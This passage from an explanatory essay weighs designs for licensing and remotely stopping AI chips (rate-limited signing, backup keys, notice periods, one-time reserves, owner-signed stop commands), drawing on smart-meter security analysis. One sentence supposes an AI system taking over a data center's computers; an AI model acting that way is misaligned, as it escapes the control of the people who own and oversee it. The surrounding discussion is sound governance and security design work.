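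The regulator could keep its key in equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day. A similar limit could reduce how many chips one theft can stop. If every stop command needed a signature from equipment that signed only 1,000 a day, an intruder with three days' access could stop 3,000 of 100,000 chips. Each command would have to apply to only one chip, and the limit would fail if the thief copied the key out of the equipment. The limit would also stretch an emergency halt of the whole fleet to 100 days, so a larger quorum would need the power to lift it.

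A limit on licenses is riskier. It would stop an intruder from signing years' worth of licenses in one night, but the intruder could use up the day's quota and leave lawful owners without any.

**Backup keys.** Anderson and Fuloria recommend that each meter contain two of the manufacturer's public keys, with the second private key kept offline, perhaps in a bank vault that only a court could open. If somebody stole the first private key, the manufacturer could use the second to introduce a replacement. This would be much cheaper than buying new meters. A companion paper, *On the security economics of electricity metering*, puts the cost of new meters at perhaps £350 each, or about £16 billion for all 47 million.

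This remedy would work well after the theft of a disablement key or the loss of a licensing key, but holders of diverted chips could still refuse to replace a stolen licensing key. The backup key would need at least as much protection as the first, and an insider might be able to reach both.

Two of the authors' suggestions would give defenders more time. The first is to require fourteen days' notice before a company switches a customer to prepayment, which would expose an attack before it took effect. Chips could give their owners similar notice of a stop command. The delay would suit action against smuggling but make an emergency halt useless. The authors expect that switch-offs during a power shortage might not wait fourteen days either, and an attacker could use those commands instead.

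The second is a reserve. A customer with an empty prepayment meter can often press a button for about 20 more kilowatt-hours. Similarly, a chip could have a one-time reserve of seven days for when licenses failed to arrive. The reserve would give a diverted chip with a five-year working life only 0.4% of its potential use. The chip would need permanent memory to record that the reserve had been used, because otherwise its holder could restart the reserve every week and never need a license.

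Anderson and Fuloria would also replace compulsory power cuts with price rises, such as from 15 pence a unit to 150 pence for two hours. Lawful chip owners might respond to a higher license price, but a smuggler with a stolen key would not pay it. Chips would also benefit less than meters from variety, because one company makes most of the leading AI chips, while three meter makers and six energy companies could produce eighteen different systems.

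### Leaving out the stop command

A design without a disablement key leaves no such key to steal, and it doesn't make a stolen licensing key more useful. Petrie's off-switch already works this way. The main drawback is that chips can't be disabled as quickly in an emergency, though short licenses can partly make up for this.

A compromise would be a stop command that also required the owner's signature. This would be much like the remote wipe on a phone, which Nvidia doesn't regard as a hardware backdoor because the user controls it. An owner could use the command to stop an AI system that had taken over a data center's computers, and a thief with only the government's key could not use it. It would not work against smugglers, because they would never sign.

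Owners might still worry that somebody would add a stop command later. Davidad proposes letting the rules permanently forbid certain future rules, which could include such a command. Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler method, in which owners install only the updates they want. That protects lawful owners from a malicious update, but it also lets holders of diverted chips refuse repairs to the license check.

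For a government concerned mainly with smuggling, a reasonable design would have week-long licenses signed by three of five independent holders, a fresh nonce for each license and no stop command. A thief would need three keys to run diverted chips and could not stop lawful ones even by copying all five. But if the license check were in firmware that the chipmaker could change with one signature, a thief would need only the firmware-signing key. To prevent this, the chip would have to require a quorum for firmware updates too, or have the license check built into its circuits.
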